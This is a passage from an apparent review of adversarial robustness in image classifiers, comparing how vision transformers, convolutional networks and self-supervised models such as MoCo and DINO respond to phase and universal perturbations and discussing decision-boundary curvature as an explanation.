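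The review also reports that small changes to the phases of an image's wave components, which determine where the waves line up to form edges, reduce the accuracy of vision transformers much more than that of convolutional networks. This again suggests that the two architectures are vulnerable in different directions. It does not mean that transformers are safer overall, and many early claims that they are compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

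Kuvshinova and colleagues' singular-vector attack fooled two transformers on only 26 and 31 percent of images. This could be because the transformers' boundary normals align less closely than those of most convolutional networks, or because their vulnerability comes from boundary curvature, which a first-order attack can miss. Nobody has done the measurements that would distinguish between these explanations.

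The training method matters as well as the architecture. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked one ResNet50 trained on labelled ImageNet images and seven trained mainly by self-supervision, which uses the images without their labels. Under universal perturbations, the supervised network lost 50 percent of its accuracy, while MoCoV3, the most robust of the self-supervised networks, lost 38 percent.

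Successive versions of MoCo differed more. The first version lost 77 percent of its accuracy to universal perturbations and the second lost 39 percent. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to a small nonlinear network that the second version adds on top of the main one during training. Switching from a ResNet to a vision transformer made MoCoV3 less robust to their attacks overall but made another method, DINO, more robust, so the effect of the architecture depends on the training objective.

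Çağatan and colleagues did not measure the decision boundaries' normals or curvature. Measuring both in the first two MoCo versions would be a good test, because the two lose very different amounts of accuracy to the same kind of attack. The first version should have much more shared positive curvature than the second if that is the cause, or normals concentrated in fewer directions if the cause is aligned slopes.

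Vision transformers would in one respect be easier to test than the older networks, because they normally use smooth activation functions and so have exact second derivatives. The method that avoids storing the Hessian works on any of these models because it needs only gradients. But the low-curvature training method does not yet extend to transformers, because Srinivas and colleagues left out self-attention, the operation transformers use to compare patches.
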